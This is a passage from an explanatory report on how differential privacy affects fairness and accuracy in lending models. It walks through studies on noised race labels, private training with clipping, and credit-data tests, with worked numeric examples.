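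Approximate fairness remains possible with privacy protection because it allows a small gap between racial groups and a small chance of failure, as the guarantees from Jagielski and colleagues do. Lenders lose little by giving up exact fairness, since sampling error alone prevents them from confirming it on new applicants. The amount of noise added to protect privacy matters much more than the loss of exact fairness.

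### Noise on race alone

Adding noise to race data to protect privacy has no effect on a race-blind model whose training never uses race. The noise can reduce disparities in a race-aware model, but it usually weakens a fairness constraint.

*A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (Makhlouf and Arcolezi, 2024) explains the effect on race-aware models mathematically. Suppose that among applicants with the same finances, 60 of 100 in group A repaid and 45 of 100 in group B did. Repayers then outnumber defaulters by 20 in A, and defaulters outnumber repayers by 10 in B, so a model that follows the majority in each group approves A and refuses B. Randomized response mixes the groups in the training data by changing the race label on some records. If ε is below about 0.69, so many of A's records are labeled B that most records labeled B belong to repayers, and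 the model approves both groups.

They prove that, under this assumption about how a model learns, the noise can shrink or preserve a gap between people with the same finances, but can't widen or reverse it. But the noise doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. If A's majority had been 10 and B's deficit 20, enough noise would have closed the gap by making the model refuse both. The researchers tested their theory on several datasets, including the German credit data, which does not record race.

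Adding noise to several characteristics can reduce disparities more than adding it to one, because age or marital status may reveal the characteristic that was hidden. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues found this in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023). They measured racial gaps in predicted risk scores using 5,915 criminal justice records, and gender gaps in predicted income using 32,561 census records. Their models took the protected attribute as an input, so a US lender could not expect the same benefit.

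For a US lender, privacy's effect on fairness constraints matters more. In *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary neural network with one that used adversarial debiasing, on census and criminal justice data. They randomized the protected attribute with ε from 0.5 to 5. More privacy made the ordinary network fairer but the debiased one less fair, because debiasing needs accurate data on the protected attribute.

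If a lender limits the measured approval gap to 4 points at an ε of 1, with two groups of equal size, the earlier arithmetic implies that the true gap can be as large as 8.7 points. The lender can correct the limit if it knows the amount of noise. Chen, Liang and colleagues propose using a small sample of people with accurate labels to correct the noisy ones before debiasing. In their main tests, 20% of the records had accurate labels.

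### Noise on the whole record

The most common way to protect whole records is to limit how much each one can change the model's weights during training, a step called clipping, and then add noise to the combined changes.

Limiting each record's influence and adding noise can both hurt a small group. Suppose 900 records from group A each push a weight up by 1, while 100 from group B each push it down by 9, so the two groups balance. If each push is limited to 1, A's total is still 900 but B's falls to 100, and the model moves in A's favour. Noise with a typical size of 50 is then about 6% of A's total and half of B's. Early experiments on images and text found larger losses of accuracy for underrepresented groups.

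Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* that many earlier studies used models poorly suited to private training. They searched separately for the best private and ordinary model designs, then compared gaps by race and sex on five datasets covering income, employment, bar exam results and repeat arrests. With private training, the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (the share of positive predictions that are correct) usually shrank or stayed negligible. None of the datasets concerned credit, and the models used race and sex as inputs.

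The two sets of findings can both be right, because one is about how much accuracy each group loses and the other is about the gap between groups. Suppose an ordinary model is right about 80% of one group and 65% of another. Adding very strong noise for privacy reduces both figures to 50%, the same as guessing. The first group loses twice as much accuracy as the second, yet the gap between them disappears. So a smaller gap doesn't show that privacy helped anyone.

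Better tuning also has limits. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) shows that when data contains many rare types of record, an algorithm cannot be private, accurate overall and also achieve higher accuracy for minorities. Under strict privacy, an algorithm can be fairer if it gives up some overall accuracy. In lending, the rare cases might be people with unusual incomes or credit histories.

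The public data a lender uses can also contain noise. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and Datta and colleagues cite a finding that this reduced the recorded population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%. Such errors would distort BISG's estimates of applicants' race.

### The cost on credit data

The most useful test on repayment data is in a UK doctoral thesis, *A Consumer Centred Investigation of Differentially Private Risk Assessment Models* (Pena, 2024). The thesis compared private and ordinary models that predicted whether borrowers repaid within two years, using 10,460 US records of home equity credit lines. At an ε above 4, the best private boosted-tree model was 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one.

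This loss, which Pena calls negligible, might matter to a lender. In the first section's example, a loss of 2 points would mean 40 more mistakes among 2,000 applicants. If half of those mistakes were loans to people who default, costing 4 each, and half were refusals of people who would have repaid, costing 1 each, the lender would lose 100, or about 15% of its profit of 685. An ε of 4 is also fairly weak protection, since it allows the odds to change 55-fold.

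Pena also checked whether privacy harmed some subgroups more than others and found that it rarely did. However, the check counted a loss as unequal only if it was at least ten times as large as other subgroups' losses, so it would not have flagged a group that lost 18 points of accuracy while others lost 2. The credit data does not record race, so the check could not show how privacy affects Black or Hispanic borrowers.

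Hossain, Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *A Secure Bank Loan Prediction System by Bridging Differential Privacy*, predicted whether a bank approved a loan, not whether the borrower repaid. Their best model was 62.3% accurate at an ε of 2 with one kind of noise, and 81.3% accurate at an ε of 1.5 with another. They cite earlier non-private models of loan approval that were 72% to 92% accurate, though not necessarily on the same data. The dataset had only 614 applications and no information on race. They also added artificial records to balance approvals and refusals before setting aside data for testing, which can make a model look more accurate than it is.

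| Study | Outcome | ε | Accuracy | Tested race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pena | Repayment | Above 4 | 2 to 3 points below an ordinary model | No |
| Hossain and colleagues, Laplace noise | Approval | 2 | 62.3% | No |
| Hossain and colleagues, Gaussian noise | Approval | 1.5 | 81.3% | No |

Both studies protected applicants' financial data, which a model needs to predict default. Protecting race alone should reduce a race-blind model's accuracy less, because the noise would affect only the fairness constraint, but neither study tested this.

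Pena also interviewed seven people from the UK credit industry, who thought lenders were unlikely to adopt differential privacy. No lender would want to be the first to accept less accurate predictions, so a regulator would probably have to require differential privacy. Applicants close to the cut-off would be most affected, because a small error can decide whether they get a loan. Lenders might also approve fewer people because of the extra uncertainty. In Pena's focus groups, consumers had mixed views, and many cared more about getting better financial options than about protecting their data.
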